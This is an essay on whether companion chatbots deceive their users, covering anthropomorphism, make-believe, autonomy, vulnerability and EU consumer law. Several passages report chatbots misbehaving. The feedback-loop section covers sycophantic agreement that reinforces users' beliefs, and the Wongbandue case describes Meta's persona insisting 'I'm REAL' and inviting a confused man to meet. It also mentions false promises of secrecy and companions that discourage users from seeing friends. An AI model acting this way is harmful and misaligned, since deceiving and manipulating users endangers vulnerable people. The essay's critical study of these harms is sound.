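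Expectations also affect what people perceive. In one virtual-reality experiment, researchers asked participants to detect other beings in a forest that contained none. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear air, but the odds the researchers gave them mattered most. Those who believed there was a 95% chance of meeting someone reported beings more often than those who believed it was 5%. The false perception arose in the participants' minds, but the researchers had created the expectation behind it. A company that advertises an AI soulmate may create a similar expectation in its users.

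The wish to predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation, matters most when something behaves in a puzzling way. Suppose a companion's replies become curt after the company changes the underlying model. The user thinks her companion is upset about last night, so she apologises. The next reply is warm, because forgiveness is a likely continuation of an apology. Her explanation is wrong, but it gives her a way to respond, and the warm reply seems to confirm it. She is predicting the companion's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". Because this works as a useful fiction, someone can rely on it without believing that the companion literally has beliefs and desires.

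Wanting company gives lonely people another reason to see a companion chatbot as a person. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking loneliness to a greater tendency to anthropomorphise gadgets. A lonely user may want "I missed you" to be true, while someone who opened the app to practise Spanish has little reason to care whether it is.

The theory explains why the same greeting can affect two people differently, or one person differently from week to week, but it explains less about how a belief develops over months of conversation. Ferrario and colleagues criticise such accounts for treating anthropomorphism as a finished psychological outcome, when a user and a chatbot often arrive at roles such as "friend" or "partner" gradually, through role-play.

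### Banal deception

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the idea of banal deception to draw attention to what users do to keep an everyday illusion going. Film audiences, similarly, see movement in a rapid series of still pictures and don't object, because they came to see movement.

Narwane and colleagues apply the idea to chatbots, quoting Natale's claim that users "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". Anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use a chatbot, and the smoother the conversation, the less reason users have to think about the machine behind it. They fill the gaps with their own social expectations, and may go along with the chatbot's humanlike performance to keep the conversation flowing. A user who answers "I missed you too" is doing this, and her answer also gives the model more affectionate text to continue.

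Narwane and colleagues therefore describe the deception as "co-produced" by the model's training and the user's projection. They admit that calling users complicit in their own manipulation may seem harsh, but they do so because people who help to sustain an illusion can also stop. They suggest raising awareness and adding friction, meaning small obstacles that interrupt the exchange. They also want auditors to follow conversations over long periods instead of judging single screenshots.

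Their short position paper has no original data, and its idea of participation covers very different people. One user plays along knowingly. Another suspects that the affection is empty but prefers not to think about it, which is closer to the self-deception that Kaczmarek examines as an ethical problem in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?* A third has never considered that the companion might not mean what it says. Only the first two "exploit" their capacity for deception in any ordinary sense.

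The difficulty is clearest in the paper's own example, the lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT became his main source of companionship and reinforced his dependence on it. Narwane and colleagues raise the possibility that users become active participants in such cases, but add that children are less able to resist and to control their actions. Participation in this sense helps explain what caused the outcome, but it doesn't make the user responsible for it.

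### False beliefs without a deceiver

Beatrice Marchegiani argues that users' illusions about chatbots matter even if they come mostly from the users' own minds and nobody has wronged them, because such beliefs undermine autonomy, the ability to act according to one's own values.

Marchegiani set out the basic argument in an essay for Oxford's 2024 Uehiro Prize in Practical Ethics. Acting autonomously requires knowing some things about what one is doing, but not everything. Marchegiani uses two tests to identify the false beliefs that undermine autonomy. Under the intentions test, a false belief does so if it breaks the link between an action and the intention behind it. Someone who wants to go to Oxford but boards a train for Cambridge by mistake fails to do what she intended. If the train stops at Oxford and she is wrong only about where it goes afterwards, her mistake is harmless.

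The materiality test comes from a 2015 British ruling on medical consent, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*. Information is material under this test if a reasonable person in the same position would take it into account when deciding. Marchegiani applies both tests to the "hi mum" scam, in which a fraudster texts a parent from an unknown number, pretends to be their child and asks for money. The parent intends to help their child but pays a stranger instead, and no reasonable parent would have paid had they known.

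Marchegiani then discusses people who mistake a chatbot for a human, using the example of a customer, Smith, who reports spam through a help chat. Smith is patient and polite because she doesn't want to hurt the person she thinks is at the other end, and she shares personal details partly because people forget things and can use discretion. Neither reason applies to software, so she is following norms for dealing with people where those norms don't serve their purpose.

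As evidence that people do this, Marchegiani cites a sales experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019). Chatbots that did not disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as experienced human workers, but sales fell by about 80% when customers knew. This is good evidence that customers consider the information material, but weaker evidence about norms, because dislike or distrust of chatbots may have been enough to stop some customers from buying.

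Companion users usually know that they are talking to software, so the 2024 essay doesn't cover most of them, but Marchegiani's later article, *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs* (2025), does. As Ferrario and colleagues summarise it, users misapply human norms when they wrongly assume that a system understands, cares or reasons as a person does. Someone can assume this while knowing that the system is a chatbot. The user who leaves her friends early so that her companion won't be lonely fails to achieve what she intended if the companion was not lonely. A reasonable person would also want to know this before leaving. Telling her that the companion is an AI doesn't help, because she already knows that.

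This argument doesn't require a deceiver. Marchegiani holds that the central problem is users' false beliefs, and that it is unclear whether anthropomorphism always involves deception if deception means intending to mislead. But under the intentions test, whether a user loses autonomy depends on why she acted. A user who says good night to her companion because she enjoys the ritual gets what she intended and loses no autonomy. Politeness toward a machine, such as Nass and his colleagues measured, is therefore not enough to show harm.

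van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, go further. They argue that chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that respect between persons requires, so people who treat them as fellow moral agents act against their own dignity. This would condemn some behaviour that Marchegiani's tests allow, and it depends on a particular account of dignity that many users need not share.

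### The feedback loop

So far the user's mind has done most of the work alone. Dohnány and colleagues, a group of psychiatrists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, argue that neither human biases nor chatbot behaviour can explain the risks separately. Their title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. They are mainly concerned with beliefs such as paranoia, but they expect the same process to reinforce the belief that a chatbot is a real companion. For a companion user it might go like this:

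1. The user asks a leading question, "You get lonely when I'm out, don't you?" She already half believes it, and people tend to favour information that fits what they believe or would like to believe.
2. The chatbot agrees: "I do. The evenings are the worst." Preference training tends to make models agreeable, and an affectionate persona makes this answer likelier still.
3. The user becomes more confident. The answer feels like independent confirmation, although she supplied the idea herself.
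4. Her next question takes the loneliness for granted: "Should I stay in tonight, then?" The model now continues a conversation in which the companion has already said that it is lonely.

A little probability shows where the user's reasoning goes wrong. A "yes" is evidence of loneliness only if the chatbot would say it more often when lonely than when not. In Bayes' rule, this ratio multiplies the odds:

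new odds = old odds × P("yes" if lonely) / P("yes" if not lonely)

If the chatbot would agree in either case, the ratio is 1 and she has learned nothing. But suppose she treats its answers like a friend's, assumes a ratio of 3 and starts with a probability of 0.20. She will reach about 0.43 after one "yes", 0.69 after two and 0.87 after three. She has overestimated the ratio, and she has also counted each answer as new evidence when the later ones partly repeat the first. Dohnány and colleagues report that users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, which here means they assume too high a ratio.

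They tested the loop in a simulation. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. Another copy played the chatbot, with one of six personas ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation lasted ten turns, and a third copy rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations, after controlling for how paranoid each side already was, more paranoia in a chatbot's message predicted more in the user's next one (β = 0.374), and more paranoia in a user's message predicted more in the chatbot's next one (β = 0.450).

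The simulation had no human participants. It shows that a language model playing a user can be drawn into the loop, but not whether people respond in the same way, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge. They also call many aspects of their proposal speculative. Two of them have seen similar dynamics in patients at British mental health clinics, but such cases can't establish cause and effect. They also cite a study by Colombatto and colleagues (2025) that fits the theory poorly. In a general knowledge task, a chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in people's beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. People may therefore defer to a chatbot because it seems knowledgeable, without thinking of it as a friend.

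If the loop works this way in people, users and companies can break it at several points. The user could ask an open question, such as "What happens in the app while I'm away?", or learn to see the chatbot as playing a role, which Dohnány and colleagues want clinicians to teach. The company could train the model to disagree when it should, and to point out its limits or direct users to other people. Starting a new conversation removes the earlier exchange from the model's input, unless the app has saved it in memory. But users can restart the loop if they start a new conversation to get away from a chatbot that has contradicted them.

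Other people can also interrupt the loop by doubting what the chatbot has confirmed. Dohnány and colleagues included questions for clinicians in a 2025 preprint of their paper, among them whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that others have questioned, and whether the patient now talks less to friends and family. Safety filters are less likely to help because they look for overtly harmful messages, and every message in the loop may be harmless on its own. Short tests before release can also miss the loop because some real conversations go on for days.

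### Companies that build for the tendency

Critics of the industry can accept this psychology and still blame the product. Companies have known since ELIZA that people anthropomorphise chatbots, and van der Rijt and colleagues write that today's chatbots appear to be deliberately designed to elicit that response. A company can profit from a belief it didn't create, as a casino can from gamblers' belief that a losing streak must end. Designers can also use each factor in the three-factor theory. A human name and backstory bring users' knowledge of people to mind, moods that change without explanation give users something to interpret, and advertising can reach people who want company.

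Defenders of the view can reply that much of the effect would remain without any such design. Dohnány and colleagues accept that anthropomorphic beliefs may come directly from a chatbot's fluency and ability to adapt to the user, which also make it useful. Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which combined experiments on humanlike cues in text-based chatbots and found that the cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, such as trust and rapport. A small effect is roughly what we would expect if users supply most of the response themselves. But Klein's average covers attitudes and behaviour in general, not false beliefs about feelings, and the effect varied with the type of cue and the task. The average also doesn't measure how much a small effect might add up to over months of daily greetings.

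The reply explains where the tendency comes from, but it does little to excuse companies. In *Mirages*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) combine the two positions, holding that some anthropomorphism is inevitable but that design choices, conscious and unconscious, affect how far it goes. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even though they can't fully control what their chatbots write, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use the product. The tendency is also widespread and well documented, which makes the result easier to foresee. A company can't stop people from reading a mind into fluent conversation without withdrawing the product, but it can train its companion not to answer "yes" when a user asks whether it gets lonely.

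## The view that most users are not deceived

People can respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind without believing that it does. A theatregoer may weep at a character's death while knowing that nobody has died. Many users may likewise be moved by "I missed you" without being misled, because they know they are talking to software. Danaher also argues, on different grounds, that apparent feelings mostly don't deceive people. Users who believe their companion has feelings may also be right.

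### Make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the messages of current chatbots are literally meaningless. The main theories of meaning each set a condition for words to mean something, for example that the speaker intends to communicate or follows social conventions, and Mallory argues that chatbots don't meet these conditions. The paper starts from the puzzle that people still read the messages, reply to them and learn from them. Either a large part of humanity is deluded, or these people are doing something that requires no false belief.

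Mallory thinks most users are playing a game of make-believe, in the sense of Kendall Walton's theory of fiction. When children declare that the floor is lava, they don't believe it, but the game requires them to imagine lava and keep off the carpet. Walton calls an object that prompts such imagining a "prop". Its maker need not have intended it for the game. For example, an actor can stab Caesar with a banana, even though it was grown as food. A language model's output can also be a prop. The user reads "I missed you" and imagines that a character, her companion, missed her.

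Users' strong feelings are not evidence that they are deceived. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues adopt this account and borrow Walton's explanation of fear at the cinema. Someone watching a film about deadly snakes is afraid because she imagines they are near, though she never believes she is in danger.

Mallory applies the account to the most famous story about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as delusional thinking. Mallory asks what else she would have believed if she had taken the program for an intelligent being. She would presumably have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. More likely, she was typing about personal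 matters and wanted privacy. Mallory concedes that Weizenbaum was there and may have had good reason for his reading. The test is useful whatever the secretary thought, because a belief affects a person's other beliefs and decisions, while something she only imagines mostly has no effect outside the game.

Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, take a similar view of robots, which they compare to ventriloquists' dummies and hand puppets. They argue that people keep track of the raw machine, the machine as a depiction, and the scene it depicts. With a companion chatbot, these might be text on a phone, that text as a message from a partner, and a partner who has been waiting three days. Some researchers who replied to the paper objected that people absorbed in an interaction treat robots as actual social agents. But how people treat robots can't by itself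 settle whether they are deceived, because someone who is pretending also acts as if the character were there.

Other philosophers have extended the idea to the time between conversations. Viewers of a sitcom imagine that its characters have been on holiday or changed jobs since the last episode. A user can likewise imagine that her companion spent three days thinking about her interview, without believing that it did.

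### What users say about themselves

Many users describe their relationships in these terms. Voinea and colleagues quote Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe he was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Someone who used a chatbot to imitate a dead person said, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". For *Authenticity In The Age Of AI*, Lopez Torres (2024) interviewed people in relationships with companion chatbots and found that they partly create the sense of authenticity themselves, for example by suspending disbelief.

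Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, looked for such patterns on a larger scale. They collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 on a Reddit forum of the same name, which had more than 27,000 members. They used software to group the posts by topic, then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to label each post in 19 ways, including how far the writer anthropomorphised the companion.

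Users treated the companion as fully human in only 1.3% of posts. They consciously role-played in another 7.5% and kept a clear distinction between the companion and a person in 1.9%. The largest group of posts, 42.2%, showed "moderate-high anthropomorphization with strong suspension of disbelief".

The 1.3% doesn't settle the question in favour of make-believe, because users who know that a companion is software can still wrongly believe that it loves them. The largest category doesn't settle it either, because it can include both people who are pretending and people who have come to believe. The labels are also rough. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the labelling with a second model, the two models agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several labels, an average of about half of the labels that either model assigned were assigned by both.

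Some members who posted don't seem to need a false belief to stay attached to their companions. One, who had found the companion more helpful than any therapist, wrote, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him". Another regularly questioned a companion named Wren about its code, and said that this "keeps me grounded" and had made their feelings stronger.

If users are only pretending, they should have few scruples about how they treat the character. Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes a study that uses make-believe to explain why people grow attached to chatbots yet feel no moral hesitation about wiping their memory or switching them off. Some members of the Reddit forum do have scruples. One knew that a companion was "'just' code" but didn't want to "force" her into a romance. Another, whose boyfriend had become uncomfortable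 with a companion called Cipher, felt that letting Cipher go "would break his heart". The second case looks more like belief by Mallory's test, because concern for the companion influenced a decision about a human relationship. Grief over a lost companion is weaker evidence of belief, because people also grieve when a favourite series ends.

The forum bans discussion of whether AI is sentient because, its moderators say, it derails the community. Members who are convinced their companion is conscious can't argue for it there, so the posts probably understate how common this conviction is. The sample also favours popular posts and may miss people who had bad experiences and left. The posts show that some people love a companion they know is artificial, but the sample can't be used to estimate what share of users do.

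### How a companion differs from a novel

Voinea and colleagues accept that companions are fictional characters, but consider them an unusual kind of fiction. They compare three media:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control after release | Almost none | Some, through updates | Some, with monitoring of individual conversations |
| Content | Fixed | Partly fixed, partly responsive | Adapts to each user |
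| Audience's role | Reads and interprets | Makes choices within rules | Helps create the story |
| Timing | Separate sessions with natural breaks | Varies, but usually has clear entry and exit points | Available at any hour, alongside daily life |

Unlike a character in a novel such as *The Idiot*, a companion chatbot responds to the user and uses material from her own life. Ayrin told Leo about a sexual fantasy, and Leo built on it by inventing two other lovers. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that says, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday". The chatbot's feeling is fictional, but the user really didn't write yesterday. The message also arrives in an app that looks much like the one she uses to text her friends, without the chapter headings or loading screens that mark off other fiction. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and presume that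 companies deliberately make it that way for commercial reasons.

Companies also send mixed signals about whether users should take the character as fiction. Character.AI displays a notice that "everything Characters say is made up", but the writer James Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, quotes the company's slogan, "Meet AIs that feel alive". A publisher might praise a novel's characters in similar words, but a companion chatbot can also tell users that it missed them, which a novel doesn't do.

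Many companion relationships also lack the clear beginning of a novel, whose reader knows that she is starting a story. In the Reddit study, 10.2% of posts described a relationship that had developed unintentionally, often from using a chatbot for work, and 6.5% described one that the writer had sought. One member joined ChatGPT out of curiosity, began adding "please" and "thank you", moved on to terms of endearment and then named it Edgar Bloom. This person may have drifted into pretending or into believing, and the steps would look the same to an observer.

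A user who starts out pretending may come to believe the pretence. Mallory points out that people often take real information from make-believe, as when they ask Siri when a film starts and arrive at the time it gives. A companion chatbot mixes such information with fiction. The same character may say that it misses the user, explain her medication and comment on her marriage, and nothing indicates which of these statements she should take literally. After some months, the idea that the character would be hurt if she left could seem as factual as the information about her medication. This mechanism is plausible, but the Reddit study can't show how often it operates, because it analysed posts and did not follow people over time.

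Neither side claims that all users are alike. Mallory considers it obvious that some people are deluded about chatbots, and mentions the controversy over LaMDA, a Google system that a company engineer claimed was sentient. Voinea and colleagues expect most users to keep the fiction separate from their lives, but offer no measurement to support this.

Fiction can also harm people who know it is fiction. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides among young men reportedly increased, although readers knew Werther was a character in a novel. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* lists emotional dependency and exploitation among the dangers that critics see in humanlike chatbots. A user could become dependent on a character she knows is invented. So even if the make-believe account is right and many users are not deluded, they may not be safe.

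### Danaher's three kinds of deception

Danaher builds on an account of deception by the philosophers Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell. Conversations have standing norms, and a speaker deceives by breaking them to serve some ulterior end. The norm is usually to tell the truth, but not always. Someone whose friend has written a bad poem may say "you must have put a lot of work into it" and stay within the rules of polite conversation. Danaher extends the idea from speech to appearance and behaviour, and distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception:

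- **External state deception** misrepresents the world outside the machine. A companion would do this if it falsely told a user that her friends had been laughing at her.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the machine has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. "I missed you" is an example, if the companion cannot miss anyone.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the machine does have. A robot that looks away while its camera keeps recording does this.

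The first kind is much like ordinary lying, and Danaher finds it practically important but philosophically less interesting. He argues that the second is mostly not deception, based on a theory he calls "ethical behaviourism". Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, so a woman concludes that her husband loves her from what he says and does. If he behaved lovingly for forty years, she would be unlikely to ask for more proof. Danaher applies the same standard to robots. If a machine consistently behaves as a loving partner would, people have the same kind of grounds for treating its affection as real, and no reason to call it fake merely because of what it is made of.

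Current companions often don't meet this standard. One member of the Reddit forum had been "married" to a companion for ten months when it rejected her declaration of feelings. She blamed the rejection on changes to the model. Another reported that GPT-5 had told her it was not the same being as the companion she had known. A spouse who behaved like this would give his partner good reason to doubt his love.

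Behaviour is also weaker evidence of feeling in a chatbot than in a person. The husband's affection is hard to explain without his feelings, unless he wants something from his wife. A language model could produce affectionate words because it was trained on a vast amount of affectionate human writing, whether or not it feels anything. Danaher could reply that chatbots should therefore have to provide more behavioural evidence, not that such evidence should be ruled out, but then users who believe that today's companions have feelings would be doing so on too little evidence.

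In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) judge deception from the perspective of the person deceived, and consider it wrong when it harms people or society, even if no one intended it. By that standard, a companion chatbot's consistent behaviour does not excuse the deception if a user leaves her friends early because she wrongly believes the chatbot is lonely.

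Hidden state deception, which Danaher calls betrayal, is harder to defend because it takes away people's chance to protect themselves. Among chatbots, the clearest case is a false promise of secrecy, like the one Meta's chatbot made. Even users who understand that a companion may not love them seem to think little about who else can see their conversations. Privacy concerns came up in just 0.9% of the Reddit posts, though people may not raise such concerns in popular posts.

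A survey of 498 people partly supports Danaher. Each participant read about a robot that practised one of the three kinds of deception, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*. Participants rated hidden state deception the most deceptive and approved of it least. But they found superficial state deception about as deceptive as external state deception, which is not what one would expect from Danaher's argument. The participants were judging short scenarios and had no relationship with the robots, and a survey can't refute a philosophical theory. Still, telling users that false signs of affection aren't deceptive would conflict with the way many people understand the word.

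### When the belief might be true

A user can be deceived about her companion's feelings only if her belief is false, and whether AI systems have experiences is disputed. In May 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Gleick quotes them at length in his reply.

Dawkins asked Claude what it was like to be Claude. The question alludes to Thomas Nagel's 1974 paper about bats, which holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Claude answered that it didn't know whether it had an inner life. It added that the conversation had felt "genuinely engaging", but that it couldn't say whether this was real pleasure. Dawkins then gave it a novel he was writing. Its response struck him as so subtle and sensitive that he exclaimed, "You may not know you are conscious,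 but you bloody well are!" He renamed it Claudia and wrote that he kept any doubts about her consciousness to himself, for fear of hurting her feelings.

Gleick regards this as the "ELIZA effect", the delusion that Weizenbaum thought he saw in his secretary. Nagel's paper was no doubt in Claude's training data, so it is not surprising that Claude recognized the allusion. Gleick also suggests that Dawkins prefers not to think about the servers that process his novel as data and generate more text.

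Gleick is right that the conversation is poor evidence of consciousness. A system trained on a great deal of literary criticism might write perceptively about a novel without feeling anything, and Dawkins moves quickly from intelligence to experience. But when Gleick mocks the idea that an algorithm could be pleased, he assumes the point in dispute. A bad argument that Claude is conscious does not prove that it isn't, so the claim that Dawkins holds a false belief also needs support. It is safer to say that Dawkins is more confident than his evidence allows.

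This criticism can also apply to companion users. Months of affectionate messages might make a user nearly certain that her companion has feelings, when informed reflection would leave her doubtful. On Tarsney's definition, the messages would have deceived her, even though nobody knows whether the companion has feelings. Claude's reply to Dawkins was more cautious than a companion's typical "I missed you", but Dawkins still concluded much more than the reply claimed.

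Even if Dawkins is right about consciousness, a companion's affectionate claims may still be false. If a model had experiences while producing a reply, that wouldn't mean it had spent the previous three days missing the user, since it typically doesn't run for her between messages. Dawkins suggests that a new Claude is born with each new conversation. If so, the one that greets a returning user in a new conversation has only just come into existence and cannot have been waiting for her.

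Some users may hold the more modest and more defensible belief that their companion has social capacities of a non-human kind. Lopez Torres discusses the concept of "sociomorphing", which Johanna Seibt and colleagues introduced for cases in which people correctly perceive such capacities. A companion responds to what the user writes, and it may keep a record of her life and adapt to her. A user who means only this when she says "it listens to me" is not mistaken, but users who say "it loves me" usually mean more.

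### The company behind the character

A user may be right about her companion's feelings, or know that its affection is fiction, and still be wrong about whose interests it serves. Clark and Fischer's account helps explain why. They say that people recognise a character, an audience and the "authorities" responsible for a robot, meaning its designers, makers and owners. At a ventriloquist's show, the authority is the ventriloquist, who is on stage, so the audience knows whose interests the act serves. In a companion app, the user sees only the character, which the company can use to disguise a sales message, as EVA AI Girlfriend does with its subscription offers.

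In the Reddit study, 2.3% of posts raised concerns about emotional manipulation by companies. One member described a model that had suddenly begun to push for flirting and touching, and another wondered whether companies would put advertisements into the companions' replies. This low percentage doesn't mean that the other members were deceived, since many may have understood the business and had no reason to write about it. But a user can know that a character is fictional without knowing what the company has instructed it to do. This would be true even if the companion had real feelings, because the company would still write its instructions and set the price of talking to it.

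## The view that deception depends on who the user is

A user can treat a companion chatbot as make-believe only if she can keep the game separate from the rest of her life. Some users can't do this, and others can most of the time but not in a bad week. An adult who set up a pirate companion for fun may read "I missed you" and laugh. A nine-year-old may believe that a friend missed him. A man in the early stages of dementia may understand on Monday that the companion is software and forget it by Thursday. All three see the same words, so a reviewer who looks only at the app can't tell which of them will believe the message.

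A hypothetical example shows why it matters who the users are. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 50 of whom have dementia. The greeting convinces 40% of those 50 that the companion missed them, but only 1% of the others. It then misleads about 30 people, roughly 20 of whom have dementia. Although 97% of users are not misled, the 5% with dementia make up two-thirds of those who are.

Tarsney's definition compares a user's belief with the one she would reach on informed reflection. This gives an odd result for some of the users that proponents of this view worry about most. A man with dementia might study all the relevant information and still conclude that his companion chatbot misses him, so a greeting that strengthened his belief would not count as deceptive. A definition based only on whether the belief is false would protect him better.

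Vulnerable people may be easier to deceive, or they may suffer more when deceived, and writers on companions often fail to distinguish the two. In *Processed Empathy*, a position paper by a clinical psychologist and a computer scientist, O'Driscoll and Dechant call the deception particularly dangerous for children, lonely people and those in a mental health crisis, which is a claim about harm. Bad advice from a companion could kill a suicidal user even if she knows it is software. Finding out whether lonely people also form more false beliefs requires studies of loneliness and attachment.

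### Inherent, situational and pathogenic vulnerability

In *Vulnerability* (2013), the philosophers Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds trace vulnerability to three sources. One is inherent vulnerability, which comes from being human. People fall ill, depend on each other and want affection, and age or disability can make these needs greater. A ten-year-old who uses a companion chatbot is inherently more vulnerable than most adults because she is still learning how other people think. So is an eighty-year-old user whose memory is failing.

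Situational vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. A woman who moves abroad for work and knows nobody in the city might spend her evenings with a companion chatbot and badly want to believe that it looks forward to them. Six months later, once she has friends, she might barely notice its greeting. Another user might stay vulnerable for years. Mackenzie and colleagues give the example of a flood, after which a family with insurance and government help may recover quickly while a family without either may not.

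Pathogenic vulnerability is a form of situational vulnerability caused by abuse, injustice, or an attempt to help that makes things worse. Suppose a lonely user downloads a companion chatbot for comfort. It acts hurt whenever she mentions her friends, so she sees less of them. After a year she is lonelier than before and has only the companion to tell, which makes her easier to mislead.

Mackenzie and colleagues also distinguish potential ("dispositional") vulnerability from actual ("occurrent") vulnerability. Every user may lose a parent some day, but a user whose mother died last week needs protection now.

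### Robots for people with dementia and for children

Philosophers were arguing about vulnerable users long before chatbots could hold a good conversation. Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that it is unethical to substitute imitations for real company. They wrote that people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are, so a care home resident who is happy because she thinks a robot is fond of her lacks what she values. They also expected care homes under financial pressure to use robots in ways that reduced human contact.

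This argument is hardest to apply to people with advanced dementia. Some care homes use Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal, to calm residents. A resident who strokes it may believe it is alive, but she may also be pretending, or may just like the fur and have no opinion. If she does believe it, a carer might reasonably think that an hour of calm is worth a false belief that affects none of her plans. The Sparrows' worry about staffing remains, since she loses human company whatever she believes about the seal.

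Sharkey and Sharkey point out in their 2021 paper on social robots that a robot's appearance can lead people to overestimate what it understands, and so to trust it to care for vulnerable people or keep them company. The person with the false belief may be a relative or a manager rather than the user. A father who thinks a talking toy understands his daughter may leave her alone with it for longer, and any harm from his mistake falls on her.

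The Sharkeys had warned in an earlier article, *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), that long hours of robot care could harm children's emotional development. Children do understand pretence. Those who play that the floor is lava know that it is carpet, but they invented that game and can stop it when they like. When a companion tells a child that it will be sad if she goes to bed, it is adding to the game, and she has little experience to help her judge whether this part is pretend. Legislators have written separate rules for minors partly for such reasons.

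### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Unlike a robot seal, a chatbot can answer someone who asks whether it is real. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the journalist Jeff Horwitz (2025) investigates a case in which the answer mattered, using the chat transcript and interviews with the user's family.

On 25 March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef, left his home in New Jersey to visit "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had created for its chatbot on Facebook Messenger. He believed Billie was a real woman in New York. While hurrying to catch a train in the dark, he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

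The whole conversation was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typo, and the chatbot started flirting. At first he addressed it as his sister, but it said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It gave him an address and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss. He never asked for romantic role-play, so it is hard to see the exchange as a game he had chosen.

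Meta did display a disclosure at the top of the chat, which read, "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate." But the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, but beside the profile picture was a blue tick, which Meta says signals that a profile is authentic. To recognize that Billie was an AI, Wongbandue had to trust the small label over the tick and the chatbot's own assurances.

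He had reasons to find this difficult. He had a stroke in 2017, and although he recovered physically, his family said he never regained the focus to work in a kitchen. By early 2025 he had bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Apart from his wife and children, his main social outlet was Facebook, where he stayed up late writing to friends in Thailand. The conversation itself contained evidence that he was vulnerable, because he told the chatbot, in often garbled messages, that he had had a stroke and was confused.

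Horwitz could not establish how Wongbandue first came across Billie, and nobody knows whether he noticed or understood the labels. He had not been diagnosed with dementia, though his wife had booked a screening for the first available appointment, three months away. Two US senators were suitably cautious when they wrote to AI companies about the case in July 2026, referring to "possible cognitive difficulties" and calling him "seemingly unaware" that Billie was AI (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2026). He might have believed the chatbot even before his stroke, since healthy people also fall for romance scams. His daughter thinks he would probably not have believed that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not said it was real. Meta declined to comment on his death.

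Four months later, a Reuters reporter chatted with Billie and other Meta personas. They again suggested meetings and offered assurances that they were real, and Billie invited the reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan. The reporter was testing the product and knew the personas were chatbots, so similar messages deceived one person and not another, as this view would predict. But this does not absolve the product, because "I'm REAL" was a false answer to a sincere question and would have been just as false if Wongbandue had not believed it. Horwitz also saw Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which did not forbid them from telling users they were real people.

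### The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

A company that writes to millions of people can't test each message on all of them, so the law needs a rule about whose reaction counts. Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts and regulators normally ask how a practice would affect the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful. A practice is misleading if it is likely to deceive this person and lead them to make a decision about the product that they otherwise wouldn't.

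The standard changes in two cases. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as teenagers, courts consider its effect on the average member of that group. They do the same for a practice aimed at everyone if it is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the company could reasonably have foreseen this.

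Whether a companion chatbot counts as deceptive can depend on which group of users is considered. In an app with a clear AI label, "I missed you" probably doesn't lead the average adult to believe that the software missed her. The directive also allows exaggeration that isn't meant to be taken literally, and a company might use this to defend the phrase "AI soulmate". In an app aimed at young teenagers, the average thirteen-year-old could react differently. For the app with 1,000 users, a regulator could set aside the 97% and ask how the greeting affects the average user with dementia.

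The belief must also affect a consumer decision. Renewing a subscription would qualify, but cutting short an evening with friends normally would not by itself. The European Commission's 2021 guidance also counts a decision to keep using a service, which fits companion chatbots well.

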